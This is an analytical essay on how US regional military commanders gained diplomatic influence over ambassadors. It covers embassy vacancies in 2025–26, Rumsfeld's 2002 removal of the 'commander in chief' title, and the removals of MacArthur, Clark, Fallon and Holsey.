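The figures for 2015 and 2018 come from the Wall Street Journal, as reported in The Daily Beast's *Trump Pushes Global Staffing Crisis to Historic Extreme*. The count for May is in Hindustan Times' *U.S. Ambassadors Are Missing in Action Under Trump*, which attributes it to slow nominations by Trump, slow confirmations by the Senate, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio's recall of nearly 30 career diplomats in December 2025. In Africa, 37 of 51 embassies had no ambassador.

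CBS News' *Shrinking of diplomatic ranks has weakened U.S. overseas influence, report says* (2026) gives the October count. It also cites an estimate by the American Foreign Service Association, the diplomats' union, that the number of senior diplomats fell from about 1,200 in January 2025 to 725 in October 2026. The number of vacancies had fallen since May but was still more than twice as high as in 2018.

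The State Department lost junior people too. About 3,000 employees left in 2025, nearly half of whom the department fired. Reuters put the loss at roughly 15 percent of US-based staff. The Financial Times put it at more than 20 percent of the workforce, according to The Daily Beast's *Insiders Expose Trump ‘Crisis’ at the State Department*. The administration also closed USAID, which had around 10,000 employees, according to The Straits Times' *US diplomats warn Trump’s policies straining ties with allies*.

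In *The State of the U.S. Foreign Service* (2026), a survey by the diplomats' union, the American Foreign Service Association, 89 percent of respondents said that policy changes had made their work harder, and 65 percent reported damage to relationships with foreign officials. Only 1,061 of the 6,400 recipients responded, and unhappy diplomats may have been more likely to do so. A State Department press adviser dismissed the respondents as "disgruntled employees". A department spokesman told CBS News that the changes had made American diplomacy quicker and more effective.

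Tom Shannon, a former ambassador to Brazil, told Hindustan Times that when he needed to see Brazil's president or foreign minister, "all I had to do was call up and they'd see me." He did not think a chargé, who runs an embassy when there is no ambassador, could do that.

### Where the influence went

Much of the influence that diplomats lost went to the President's envoys. Reuters interviewed more than 50 American diplomats and officials, and dozens of foreign ones, for *Trump's diplomatic overhaul pushes allies toward back channels*, which The Telegraph India published. The two most prominent envoys were Steve Witkoff, a property developer and friend of Trump's with no previous diplomatic experience, and Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law, who had no formal government title. Some foreign governments now tried to reach these two men before trying official channels.

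Other governments worked through people close to Trump. South Korean officials who wanted lower tariffs bypassed the American trade negotiators and got to know Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Japan went through Masayoshi Son, the founder of the investment company SoftBank, who plays golf with Trump.

These governments were looking for someone who knew what the President wanted, and the State Department often did not. On 7 April 2026, Trump warned Iran that "a whole civilization will die tonight", and European governments asked the department whether he was considering nuclear weapons. According to a European diplomat, its officials replied that they didn't know what he meant.

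Trump had also cut the staff of the National Security Council from hundreds to a few dozen. Bridget Brink, the ambassador to Ukraine until April 2025, used to join the council's meetings from Kyiv under President Biden. Under Trump those meetings stopped, and someone told her to "just call people". When the United States suddenly cut off military aid to Ukraine in March 2025, she asked the Pentagon, the State Department and the White House why, and got no answer. Brink resigned in protest at Trump's policy and later ran for Congress as a Democrat, but The Telegraph India carried similar accounts from other officials. A White House official replied that the meetings had continued, but were smaller and focused on Trump's priorities.

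A senior title was not enough to give Brink influence. She was a Senate-confirmed ambassador in charge of a thousand people in a country at war, but she could not find out what her own government was doing. Access to the President probably mattered in the 1990s too. Zinni argued his case to Clinton at Camp David, and senior officials from across the government sided with Blair against the ambassador in Jakarta.

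### Did the commanders gain as well?

In February 2026 a regional commander, Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command, joined indirect talks with Iran in Oman, wearing his dress uniform. It was the first time he had taken part, according to AP's *Trump turns to US military leaders for diplomatic efforts on Iran* (2026). Trump was also using the Army secretary, Dan Driscoll, in talks between Russia and Ukraine, but Driscoll is a civilian and not a regional commander.

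Former officials and analysts disagreed about why Cooper was there. Elisa Ewers, who worked on national security for Presidents Bush and Obama, took his presence as a sign that the administration undervalued diplomats and relied too much on the military. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings thought Cooper's job was to "signal resolve and to intimidate". Eliot Cohen, a former State Department official, was less surprised, because American generals had taken part in arms control talks with the Soviet Union.

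Michael Singh, who handled the Middle East at the National Security Council under Bush, thought Cooper was there for his expertise. Singh told AP that Witkoff and Kushner were not specialists on Iran, while Cooper knew the region and could call on military experts to judge any nuclear concession. His explanation best fits the idea that commanders filled a vacuum. William Burns, a former deputy secretary of state, complained that career diplomats were absent from later talks with Iran. An experienced diplomat with a team of specialists might have provided much of what Cooper did.

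Cooper's friendships in the region look like Zinni's. He has had a Sabbath dinner with the head of Israel's armed forces, visited the president of the United Arab Emirates, and played basketball with the president of Syria, according to Hindustan Times' *Admiral Cooper, the Warrior Diplomat Running Trump’s War in Iran*. But he did not need empty embassies to make friends there, because he had been building relationships for years and was already commanding naval forces in the region in 2021.

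The effect of the vacancies is also hard to separate from that of the war. The United States attacked Iran at the end of February, and any head of Central Command would have become more important to Trump and to the Gulf's rulers, even with an ambassador in every capital. Africa would be a better place to test whether commanders gain influence when ambassadors are missing. Nearly three-quarters of American embassies there had no ambassador in May, and the United States was not fighting a war on that scale there. If the theory is right, the head of Africa Command should have gained more influence than Cooper. Reporters covering the vacancies wrote mainly about the President's envoys and the wars in Iran and Ukraine, so there is little evidence either way.

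On 29 October 2026 Cooper briefed Trump in person, with Witkoff and Vice President JD Vance present, according to Ya Libnan's *Top U.S. Middle East commander briefs Trump on Iran blockade* (2026). Trump wanted to hear directly from him whether the naval blockade of Iran was working. Cooper also reported on the operation to guide oil tankers out of the Strait of Hormuz and the military's part in the economic pressure on Iran. Few ambassadors had such access, but the subjects he covered were military and within his job. Vance had sent Iran the proposal to restart negotiations in a letter, which Qatari mediators delivered.

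## What did Rumsfeld's change of title in 2002 alter?

Defense Secretary Cohen had told the commanders to "shape" their regions, so a later secretary could have told them to stop. Michael O'Hanlon, in his Brookings review, thought Donald Rumsfeld had done much to reduce their influence, and cited the loss of their title as one example. On 24 October 2002 Rumsfeld reserved "commander in chief" for the President and told the Pentagon to stop using "CINC" for military officers.

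### How the order came about

The U.S. Department of Defense's file on the order, *The Title "Commander in Chief"* (2002), also contains an earlier draft, a covering memo and a legal opinion. On 17 June 2002 Rumsfeld's office sent a draft to six senior officials, none of whom was a commander who would lose the title. The six, who included General Richard Myers, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and William Haynes, the department's general counsel, had two days to agree or object.

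The earlier draft in the file is probably the one these officials received. It gave two reasons for the change: the Constitution makes the President commander in chief, and the acronym "CINC" caused confusion because people used it for both combatant commanders and some officers within the services. Under the draft, everyone would have called the heads of the commands "combatant commanders", a term the Pentagon's dictionary already defined.

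In his covering memo, Myers told Rumsfeld that he had drafted the order himself, and he too mentioned confusion over the acronym. As Chairman, Myers was the commanders' spokesman in Washington, so he was unlikely to lead an attack on them. But the idea may have been Rumsfeld's. Federal Computer Week's *Intercepts* column reported in November 2002 that Rumsfeld disliked hearing the title applied to anyone but the President and had already stopped using it for the commanders. When Myers was about to retire, the Los Angeles Times' *General Ranked on Rumsfeld Campaign* reported that people in the Pentagon debated whether he stood up to Rumsfeld enough.

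The signed order is shorter than the draft and gives no reasons at all. Offices could keep using old stationery until it ran out, and old signs until their next regular maintenance. An attached list gave new titles to the heads of twelve commands:

| Kind of command | Commands on the list |
|---|---|
| Regional | Northern, Southern, Pacific, European, Central |
| Functional | Joint Forces, Transportation, Special Operations, Strategic |
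| International | United Nations Command, Combined Forces Command, North American Aerospace Defense Command |

Each officer's title became "Commander" followed by the name of the command, as in "Commander, U.S. Central Command". None of the new titles included the word "combatant".

The old title took some time to disappear. StrategyPage's *Leadership* (2002), a light-hearted column, mentioned rumours of betting pools on what shorthand would replace "CINC". In July 2003 Senator John Warner welcomed General Tommy Franks, who had just left Central Command, to a hearing. In a transcript on the website Leading to War (2003), Warner calls him "commander in chief of the forces, CENTCOM", but in the official record, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 108-654*, the title is "Commander of U.S. Central Command".

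### Why Rumsfeld did not need the President's signature

The under secretary for personnel had proposed asking the President to make the change formally. The President designates the military's "positions of importance and responsibility" under section 601 of *Title 10*, and the Pentagon had usually asked him to change a title in those designations before using a new one. But Haynes concluded that Rumsfeld could act on his own authority.

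Haynes began with section 164, the law that sets out the commanders' powers. It calls the officer "commander of a combatant command", never "commander in chief", so he inferred that "in chief" was "merely honorific". He also thought the Secretary of Defense's authority over the whole department included deciding how to address subordinates.

Haynes then considered the objection that if a title is an essential part of a position the President has designated, only the President might be able to change it. He replied that section 601 requires the President to designate positions, not to bestow titles. He said a title only identifies the position, and changing it "would not alter the position". In any case, President Bush seemed to agree with the change, since his latest Unified Command Plan and his recent nominations to the Senate used "commander" for the heads of the combatant commands.

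Changing the title was harder for the three international commands because the agreements that created them do use "commander in chief". Haynes thought the change would not affect the substance of these agreements, but the United States could not rewrite them without its partners' consent. He suggested informing the partners and perhaps letting the three officers keep the old title for a while when dealing with other countries. Rumsfeld's order did not include that exception. The President's plan still used "Commander in Chief" for the head of the North American Aerospace Defense Command, which the United States shares with Canada, although the same officer's title at Northern Command was "Commander".

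If Haynes was right, the order took away none of the commanders' legal powers, because those came from section 164, not the title. The opinion does not settle whether the title had helped them in other ways, such as by impressing a foreign president.

### Tidying up, or a demotion?

The documents describe the change as a minor constitutional correction, but O'Hanlon thought Rumsfeld wanted to reduce the commanders' prestige and chose "combatant commanders" to avoid any suggestion that they had responsibilities beyond planning and fighting wars.

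O'Hanlon gave no source for that motive, and the wording of the order does not support it well. Rumsfeld usually said "combatant commander", but he left the phrase out of the official titles. He also didn't invent it to lower the commanders' standing, since Congress already called their organisations combatant commands. In April 2002 the phrase had already appeared in the U.S. Department of Defense's press release *Unified Command Plan* (2002) and in a briefing by Myers that CNN (2002) transcribed.

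The functional commands are also hard to explain on O'Hanlon's reading. Nobody worried that the head of Transportation Command was running American foreign policy, yet he lost the title on the same day as the head of Central Command. But Rumsfeld could hardly have taken it from the regional commanders alone without making the insult obvious. Officials would also be unlikely to write in a memo that the Secretary wanted to humble his generals, so the lack of such a reason in the file proves little.

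Rumsfeld believed that changing a word could change how people saw a policy. In the Miller Center's *Donald Rumsfeld Oral History*, he recalled dropping "national" from "national missile defense" because it gave allies the impression that the United States would protect only itself. He may have thought about "commander in chief" in a similar way. The endnotes in The Rumsfeld Papers' *Part 8* show that his memoir cites the order, but we can't infer his motive from a citation.

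Rumsfeld's other decisions that year do not suggest that he wanted to shrink the commanders' job. The new Unified Command Plan, which took effect on 1 October 2002, three weeks before he signed the order, assigned every part of the world to a commander for the first time. Mexico, for example, had long been outside any command's area. At the April briefing, Myers said this would help "our military relationships with respect to all nations" (transcript, Federation of American Scientists, 2002). Rumsfeld would have had little reason to approve the change if he had wanted commanders to think only about war.

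Rumsfeld also asked his staff for options that included giving combatant commanders money to buy joint command systems directly, according to papers released by the U.S. Department of Defense. That would have made the commanders less dependent on the services.

The best evidence for a demotion comes from a year earlier. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Rumsfeld's office looked for ways to reorganise the commands around terrorism and homeland defence. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's official history of the Unified Command Plan, Rumsfeld asked the service chiefs on 1 October 2001 about a plan to put three-star officers in charge of Southern Command and Strategic Command and place both under other commands. The head of Southern Command would have lost a star and the direct line to the Secretary, which probably mattered more to Latin American governments than the words "in chief".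 Those who drew up the plan knew, or could have known, that Southern Command had survived earlier reviews largely because of its direct ties with powerful Latin American officers.

But Rumsfeld's office was not trying to weaken every regional commander. Stephen Cambone, one of its senior policy officials, suggested merging neighbouring regions into three very large commands so that commanders would think more globally. Their commanders would have had far larger areas than Zinni or Blair. None of this happened in 2002, and both Southern Command and Strategic Command were still listed as combatant commands that October.

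The constitutional explanation therefore fits the evidence better. Rumsfeld may also have enjoyed asserting his authority over the commanders, but he had much more effective ways to do that.

### War plans and deployments

As the link between the President and the commanders, Rumsfeld took part in military planning in detail. An aide told the Los Angeles Times (2003) that the plan for invading Iraq came out of "literally countless conversations" between Rumsfeld and Franks. According to O'Hanlon, Rumsfeld pushed for a somewhat smaller force than the Army and Central Command had first wanted, and for more special operations troops. He and George Tenet, the director of the CIA, also had considerable influence on the plan for Afghanistan. That war began a year before the change of title, so Rumsfeld did not need to change the commanders' title to shape their plans.

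It is less clear how often Rumsfeld overruled his commanders. He wrote in his memoir that none of them had ever asked for more forces, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Book review*. The reviewer pointed out that both Franks and Tenet said they could not get the extra American troops they needed to trap Osama bin Laden at Tora Bora, in Afghanistan. Both accounts may be partly true, because a general might well stop asking for a large force after dozens of conversations with a secretary who wanted a small one.

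Deployments also affected the commanders' diplomatic work. Rumsfeld tried to bring American troops home from the Balkans and Egypt's Sinai peninsula, but Secretary of State Colin Powell, who wanted them to stay, defeated him on both. Rumsfeld had more success with China, where he cut back visits and exchanges between the American and Chinese armed forces. O'Hanlon called this cut partial and perhaps temporary. It is still the clearest example of Rumsfeld reducing a regional command's diplomatic work, which he did by changing policy towards one country.

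Rumsfeld may also have wanted to shorten the commanders' tours. Cole (2003), in *Leadership*, a short item on StrategyPage, claimed that Rumsfeld wanted regional commanders to serve two years instead of four and to carry out changes designed in his office. Cole gave no source, and O'Hanlon put the usual tour at three years. If the claim was true, the plan could have seriously damaged diplomacy like Zinni's, which depended on getting to know rulers over several years.

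Rumsfeld's close supervision did not necessarily make a general less influential with the rest of the government. Eric Edelman, the Pentagon's top civilian policy adviser late in Rumsfeld's tenure, had growing doubts about the strategy in Iraq. He felt shut out of the "tight connection" between Rumsfeld and his generals in the field, according to HeraldNet's *Exit Strategy*. A commander who talked to the Secretary every day had less freedom to make his own plans, but had better access to the Secretary than most diplomats and even senior civilians in the Pentagon.

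### Did the commanders do less diplomacy afterwards?

O'Hanlon thought Rumsfeld had "remedied much" of any excessive military influence on foreign policy. But he was writing in 2003, and much of the evidence since then suggests otherwise. The Pentagon's worldwide fund for foreign armies and the growing numbers of soldiers that Senate staff found in embassies both date from Rumsfeld's time in office. Rumsfeld could control his commanders tightly and still let the Defense Department as a whole gain influence relative to the State Department.

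The commanders also kept most of what had made them useful to foreign governments, including their four-star rank, aircraft, staffs and ability to arrange training and exercises. Zinni had pointed to his rank, not his title, when the Joint Staff tried to stop him from showing his plan to diplomats.

A title can matter if people use it to judge whom to take seriously, as Malis thought they did with ambassadors. A foreign minister who saw the order as a public rebuke might have started to ignore the commander, even though the commander's powers had not changed. But the rebuke would have been easy to miss, because the old signs could stay up until their next maintenance.

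Some governments cared more about an officer's authority than his title. In 1995 General John Shalikashvili, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, discussed whether to put India and Pakistan under the same regional commander. He wondered whether the two countries thought such an officer would decide which of them America fought beside, or would only run exercises. If they thought he only ran exercises, Shalikashvili believed, a large country like India would rather take important matters straight to Washington. He also said that the Chinese would not talk to an officer who was Commander in Chief of the United Nations Command, which had fought China in the Korean War, and shortening that title to "Commander" would hardly have changed their minds.

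We cannot measure the title's effect by comparing commands, because all nine commanders lost it at once, while the 11 September attacks were also changing what the commands did. Ian Campbell, a former Marine officer, made a broader comparison in his American University dissertation. According to Inkstick's *How Much Do the President's Beliefs Influence Military Combatant Commands?*, he studied Southern Command and Pacific Command under Presidents Clinton, Bush and Obama, using testimony to Congress, military reports and more than thirty interviews with senior officials.

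Campbell found that presidents had different beliefs about what the military should do and made policies to match, but that these policies did not reliably change what the commands did. A president's views had more effect where there was an obvious military threat, as in Korea. Where the White House gave less attention, the commands mostly carried on as before. If a president's policies often failed to change a command's habits, a new title was unlikely to change them.

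Campbell did not study Central Command, where the wars gave Rumsfeld far more reason to intervene. He also rejected the common claim that the Defense Department had taken over American foreign policy, which did not match what he had seen in the Pacific. But when he first arrived in Okinawa as a young officer, after Rumsfeld had dropped the title, he expected drills and exercises and found Pacific Command coordinating disaster relief and diplomatic visits across the ocean. The complaint about the commanders also persisted. *Putting Combatant Commanders on a Demand Signal Diet* (Eaglen, November 2020) quoted the Washington Post's comparison with Roman proconsuls, this time to argue that the commanders asked for too many forces.

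## What happened when a commander went beyond policy?

In his Brookings review of *The Mission*, Michael O'Hanlon found little evidence that the regional commanders had "systematically overstepped their proper powers" or pursued policies that their civilian superiors opposed or did not know about. General Wesley Clark, who most clearly went further than the Clinton administration wanted, was "in effect fired".

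But O'Hanlon himself quotes Dana Priest's explanation that her book was a criticism of civilians, and she had not accused the commanders of disobedience. "We have ceded so much responsibility to the military," she told C-SPAN. She blamed leaders in Congress, the White House and the State Department for not finding better ways to deal with other countries, and Pentagon leaders for not thinking enough about the places where they sent troops.

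O'Hanlon and Priest agreed on many of the facts. O'Hanlon pointed out that William Perry, Cohen's predecessor as Defense Secretary, had deliberately pushed the armed forces into peacekeeping and exchanges with foreign armies, and he concluded that diplomacy was part of the commanders' "new job descriptions". Priest also thought the commanders were doing what the President and the Secretary had asked.

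O'Hanlon and Priest disagreed about whether it was wise to ask soldiers to protect civilians and help rebuild. O'Hanlon argued that if the 82nd Airborne Division had to be in Kosovo anyway to deter fighting, its soldiers might as well do this work too. Priest had watched American soldiers there try to evict an Albanian family from a Serb's house because the United Nations police would not do it. The soldiers handcuffed the mother in front of her screaming children. According to The Daily Princetonian, Priest described "a mismatch between the mission and the training and culture". The soldiers had not defied anyone, so the eviction supports Priest's argument without weakening O'Hanlon's.

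O'Hanlon asked whether the commanders' civilian superiors disapproved, but not whether Congress did. Priest told C-SPAN that special forces could work in countries such as Indonesia, against Congress's wishes, through a legal loophole that they and "their bosses" in the civilian office of the Secretary of Defense had created. O'Hanlon accepted that commanders occasionally used their power without Congress knowing, but thought Congress could usually see the important parts of their work.

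### MacArthur and the war with China

The best-known dismissal was that of General Douglas MacArthur, long before anyone called the commanders proconsuls. In 1950 he headed Far East Command and led the United Nations forces in the Korean War. President Truman wanted to confine the war to Korea, but after China entered it late that year, MacArthur wanted to attack targets in China and use Chinese Nationalist troops from Taiwan.

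They had already clashed in August 1950, when MacArthur sent a veterans' organisation a message about Taiwan's military importance that conflicted with Truman's policy. Truman made him withdraw it, but the text had reached the press by then. In December Truman ordered officials and commanders to clear public statements on foreign policy with Washington.

In March 1951 the Joint Chiefs told MacArthur that Truman was preparing to propose peace talks. MacArthur then issued his own statement, in which he belittled China's military strength, hinted that the war could spread to its coast, and offered to meet the enemy's commander himself. Truman gave up his proposal. On 5 April the leader of the House Republicans read out a letter in which MacArthur supported using Chinese Nationalist troops. Six days later Truman dismissed him, with the agreement of the Joint Chiefs.

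Truman dismissed MacArthur almost eight months after their first clash, and lost a lot of public support because the general was popular. MacArthur came home to huge crowds and addressed Congress. The Senate held long hearings, at which the Joint Chiefs defended Truman's decision.

MacArthur had also exceeded his instructions in the autumn of 1950, and kept his job. The Joint Chiefs had told him to use only South Korean troops near the Chinese border, but in October he sent Americans towards it. When the Chiefs asked why, he said it was a military necessity. They let him continue, probably because he had just won a great victory at Inchon with a landing they had doubted would work. China attacked in force within weeks.

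### Zinni and the Iraqi exiles

General Anthony Zinni opposed a plan to overthrow Saddam Hussein that had strong support in Congress. In the autumn of 1998 Congress offered up to $97 million to groups that wanted to overthrow Saddam. Supporters of one exile, Ahmed Chalabi, claimed that he could defeat Saddam with 1,000 men if Central Command came to his aid. In a 2008 talk, *What Went Wrong in Iraq*, Zinni called the plan "patently ridiculous" and said Saddam's intelligence services had infiltrated Chalabi's group.

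Zinni criticised the law soon after Congress passed it, and again before the Senate Armed Services Committee on 28 January 1999. According to RFE/RL's *Washington Journal* (1999), he counted as many as 91 possible opposition groups and warned that dozens of them might compete for power if Saddam fell. Walter Slocombe, the Pentagon's top civilian policy official, testified with him and defended the administration. Slocombe distinguished what the groups could do at the time from a long-term effort to change Iraq's government.

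Slocombe's answer differed from Zinni's enough to embarrass the administration, though the two did not flatly contradict each other. At a U.S. House hearing later that year, a member quoted Zinni's testimony alongside President Clinton's promise to support the opposition as a sign of "some confusion within the administration".

Priest told C-SPAN that the administration "muzzled" Zinni for criticising the plan in Congress. The ban on his talking to the press cannot have been complete. He gave the Associated Press an interview, printed in Deseret News, on his way home from the Gulf in December 1998, and he met journalists in Tashkent in May 2000. A month later he asked to talk to the Pentagon's own news service, according to DVIDS's *CENTCOM Chief Zinni Talks Issues, Bids Farewell*. The ban may have begun after the January hearing, or applied mainly to reporters the Pentagon did not trust.

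The earlier rebuke of Zinni over his six-point programme was private. According to Clancy, it came after Zinni had met Cohen, the Speaker of the House and the leaders of both parties in the Senate.

In 2008 Zinni remembered Cohen much more kindly. He said Cohen had twice taken him to people who could change a policy he disagreed with, once to Clinton and once to the congressional leaders, to explain why he thought supporting Chalabi was a mistake. Cohen was sometimes frustrated by what Zinni said at hearings but "never chewed me out for it". By then Zinni was attacking Rumsfeld's Pentagon for silencing officers, which gave him a reason to present Cohen's as more tolerant.

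Both versions could be true. Cohen seems to have let Zinni argue with him in private and answer senators honestly, but stopped him when he promoted a programme of his own or talked too freely to reporters. Zinni thought a commander should voice opinions on policy but not make policy. He served the usual three years in command, and the administration did not change its policy.

Zinni had more trouble after he retired. He spoke out against the coming invasion of Iraq, and an officer at Central Command later told him that General Tommy Franks, Zinni's successor, could have help with the planning from "anybody but Zinni". Joint Forces Command, where Zinni had been advising senior officers, also banned him. This is Zinni's own account, and he heard part of it second-hand.

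### Clark's other bosses

Clark could get around the Secretary of Defense more easily than Zinni could. As head of European Command he answered to Cohen, but like every head of that command, he was also NATO's top military commander. In that post he answered to the alliance's governments, so he had to talk to European prime ministers and to NATO's secretary general, Javier Solana. He also knew senior people in the White House and the State Department, partly from the negotiations that ended the war in Bosnia in 1995.

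In March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to stop its forces driving ethnic Albanians out of Kosovo. Clinton said at the start that he did not intend to send ground troops to fight. Clark wanted heavier bombing, Army attack helicopters and preparations for a possible invasion. Cohen and the Joint Chiefs were much more cautious. The Army sent the helicopters to Albania, but Washington never let Clark use them in combat.

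Clark kept making his case to the allies, some of whom agreed with him. Tony Blair, the British prime minister, was openly pressing for a ground force. Clark also appeared often on television, until Cohen told him, through General Hugh Shelton, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to stay off it.

By June the administration was considering an invasion much more seriously, and Yugoslavia gave in before NATO had to decide whether to launch one. O'Hanlon thought that Clark's side had largely won the argument but that his superiors did not forgive "the general's chutzpah and public assertiveness". In July, less than two months after the war, Shelton called Clark to tell him that General Joseph Ralston would replace him the following spring. The Pentagon said Ralston needed a new post because his term as vice chairman was ending.

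Clark left in May 2000, after about two years and ten months in the job. O'Hanlon's description of him as "in effect fired" is reasonable, because Clark had expected to stay longer, as some of his predecessors had. Someone who didn't know about the quarrel, though, might have taken his departure for an ordinary change of command.

If Cohen meant to deter other commanders from lobbying allies and the White House, Clark's example was mixed, because he had helped to change the policy before he lost his post. Because Clark also held a NATO job, allies could resist his orders. When Russian troops occupied the airport at Pristina, Kosovo's capital, in June 1999, he ordered the British general Mike Jackson to block the runway. Jackson refused, and the British government supported him.

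### Fallon and Iran

Admiral William Fallon took over Central Command in March 2007, when there was much talk in Washington of an attack on Iran. President Bush wanted to keep that option open. Fallon said publicly that the constant talk of war did not help.

In March 2008 *Esquire* published a long profile of Fallon by Thomas Barnett, who had travelled with him. Barnett portrayed him as the man standing between the President and a war with Iran. Fallon resigned within days, after about a year in command. He denied disagreeing with the President's aims, but said reports of a disagreement had become a distraction. Defense Secretary Robert Gates accepted the resignation and also said there was no significant difference between Fallon and the administration.

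If Gates meant what he said, Fallon lost his post because other people thought he was defying the President. A foreign government that believed the article might have concluded that Bush's warnings to Iran were empty, even if Fallon was following orders. But Gates may have been trying to make it easier for Fallon to leave quietly. Bush did not attack Iran in his last ten months in office, but there were many other reasons not to, and we can infer little from Fallon's departure about how much he influenced that decision.

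### Holsey and the boat strikes

Admiral Alvin Holsey's case is different because his superiors reportedly thought he was doing too little. He headed Southern Command in September 2025, when American forces began destroying boats that the Trump administration said were smuggling drugs. On 16 October Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Holsey would retire at the end of the year, although he had served less than one year of a posting that usually lasts three.

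An American official told The New York Times that Holsey had raised concerns about the attacks, according to WLRN's *Head of the U.S. Military’s Southern Command is stepping down, officials say* (2025). CNN's sources said that Hegseth thought Holsey was not moving aggressively enough against traffickers, while officials at Southern Command doubted that the strikes were legal. Britzky, in *Commander in charge of US military operations in the Caribbean retires*, reports that the dispute culminated in a meeting at the Pentagon on 6 October between Holsey, Hegseth and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Dan Caine. Holsey offered to leave his post, but they put off a decision.

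Hegseth may already have wanted Holsey to go. Five people, three of them officials, told Reuters that Hegseth had pushed him out (Stewart 2025, *US admiral leading US troops in Latin America to step down*). One of the officials said that talk of dismissing Holsey had begun about two weeks before the announcement, which would be a few days before the meeting.

The trouble between Hegseth and Holsey may have started before the boat strikes. Hegseth had already lost confidence in Holsey by then, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Independent. Earlier in the year Hegseth had wanted plans to "reclaim" the Panama Canal and thought Holsey was slow to produce them. He also suspected that the admiral was involved in leaks about the plans, according to the Libertarian Institute's *Hegseth Ousted Head of US Southern Command Who Raised Concerns*.

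The people involved deny most of this. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote in a post that there had been "no hesitation or concerns about this mission" (quoted in Newswav's *Hegseth forced out US Navy admiral who had legal concerns*). Holsey told senior lawmakers behind closed doors that his decision was personal and unrelated to operations, according to the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee (Stars and Stripes, 2025). U.S. Southern Command's account of the 12 December handover, *Lt. Gen. Pettus Assumes Command of SOUTHCOM; Adm. Holsey Retires* (2025), quotes Caine telling Holsey that he had made "an incredible difference".

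Hegseth probably forced Holsey out. The press reports rely mostly on unnamed sources, but several news organisations got similar accounts, and few officers choose to retire two years early during the largest operation of their careers. It is less certain how far Holsey resisted the strikes.

If the reports are right, the dispute was about carrying out a policy the White House had already chosen. Holsey had little control over the strikes, which special operations forces carried out, and he reportedly objected that some of the units involved belonged to other chains of command. Nobody seems to have objected to his diplomacy. In the week of the announcement he visited Antigua and Barbuda and Grenada, and in his farewell speech he urged his successor to stand by the region's partners. A commander who was welcome in foreign capitals could still lose his post within weeks if the Secretary of Defense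 stopped trusting him.

### The means of control

The President can dismiss a commander at any time, and a Secretary of Defense can usually arrange a retirement instead. How much the threat matters depends partly on the officer's age. O'Hanlon noted that a regional command is usually an officer's last job before retirement. A commander in the third year of a three-year term has no promotion to protect and can lose only a few months in the job, as Clark did. The short term does more than the threat of dismissal to keep a commander from becoming indispensable, because each successor has to get to know the region's rulers again.

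Civilians can also limit what a commander does without removing him. They can delay a trip or change its schedule, as they did with Admiral Dennis Blair's visit to Jakarta in 2000. Restricting a commander's contact with the press is even easier, since Washington can give the order quietly, but such orders can also make oversight harder. Priest could report on the commanders' growing role because four of them let her travel with them. If a Secretary kept every commander away from reporters, the public would know less about that role.

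The Senate must confirm each commander, but it votes before anyone knows how the officer will behave in command. Lieutenant General Francis Donovan, whom Trump chose to replace Holsey, appeared before senators in January 2026. According to Military Times' *Senate approves Donovan as US Southern Command head* (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren asked whether it was sedition for someone in the military to question whether an order was illegal. Donovan replied that when he found an order unclear, he asked headquarters to clarify it. The Senate approved him by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted.

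Senators also get a promise at confirmation that they can use later. Zinni recalled that at his hearing in 1997, the committee's chairman made him swear to give his honest opinion even if it went against the administration's policy. When senators asked him about the Iraqi exiles, he was keeping that promise to Congress by contradicting the administration.

Hearings therefore let Congress find out what a commander is doing, and they let the commander argue against the administration in public without breaking any rules. The Pentagon tries to limit the effect of such dissent. In a form in its *Congressional Testimony Review* (2005), the Joint Staff asked officials to check testimony by the head of Central Command and other generals for security, accuracy and "correct policy". The deadline was three weeks after the hearing, so anything the generals had said against the policy was already public.

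### What the dismissals leave out

These cases support O'Hanlon's point that a commander who openly challenged a president, or seemed to, usually lost his post or some of his freedom to speak. But that alone doesn't support O'Hanlon's broader claim that the commanders' influence was under control.

Dismissals are easy to find because they make the news. But if a commander gradually took over an embassy's work and the Secretary was pleased with the results, no one would have had a reason to fire him. We cannot learn how often that happened by counting dismissals.

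None of these commanders lost his post for overshadowing an ambassador, which is what the diplomats were complaining about. Truman, Cohen and Hegseth fell out with their commanders mainly over the use of force, and the rumours about Fallon concerned a possible war. MacArthur's offer to negotiate with the enemy was diplomacy, but it was only one part of his quarrel with Truman.

Publicity seems to have mattered at least as much as disobedience. Truman acted after a congressman read MacArthur's letter aloud, Cohen objected to Clark's appearances on television, and Fallon resigned over a magazine article. Blair kept promoting his "security communities" despite official opposition, but he finished his tour at Pacific Command. His idea was less urgent than a war and attracted much less attention. If it influenced American policy, as Priest thought, he is the best counterexample to the view that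 Washington stopped commanders who went beyond policy.

Superiors may also tolerate an officer's initiative while it works and disown it when something goes wrong. Priest found a well-documented example at a much lower level in Kosovo, where a battalion commander in the 82nd Airborne told his men to break the power of Albanian militants who were attacking Serbs. His soldiers took on detective work, and some of them roughed people up during interrogations. Then a sergeant in the battalion murdered a young Albanian girl. An Army investigator concluded that the commander's plan went beyond what his superiors intended and that they had not known about it.

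Priest told C-SPAN that this was not true. Visiting generals with up to three stars had heard briefings on the plan, and important visitors came to the town because they regarded the unit as a model. A later Army investigation confirmed that higher commanders had known. The battalion commander received a letter of reprimand. An investigator who relied on the first report would have concluded that he had exceeded his orders, but his superiors had watched him do it and approved.

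Replacing a commander also leaves the job unchanged, because the successor inherits the aircraft, staff, programmes for foreign armies and invitations. Zinni left Central Command in 2000 after quarrelling with the Pentagon and Congress over Iraq, but he told DVIDS that he was happy with the choice of Franks, who knew the region and its people well. He expected "a continuation in growth and improvement on all the things we've done".

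## Which reforms tried to restore the diplomats' lead, and did they work?

Replacing a commander leaves the job unchanged, so reformers looked for ways to change the job or give diplomats a comparable one. The State Department sent diplomats to work inside the commands. Several military officers proposed appointing a civilian of equal or higher rank for each region. In 2025 the Pentagon prepared a plan to merge some of the commands, though probably not to help the diplomats.

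### Diplomats inside the commands

The simplest arrangement is the political adviser, a senior diplomat whom the State Department lends to a commander's staff. The adviser can warn that a visit will embarrass an ambassador or explain why a foreign president is angry, but the commander can ignore the advice.

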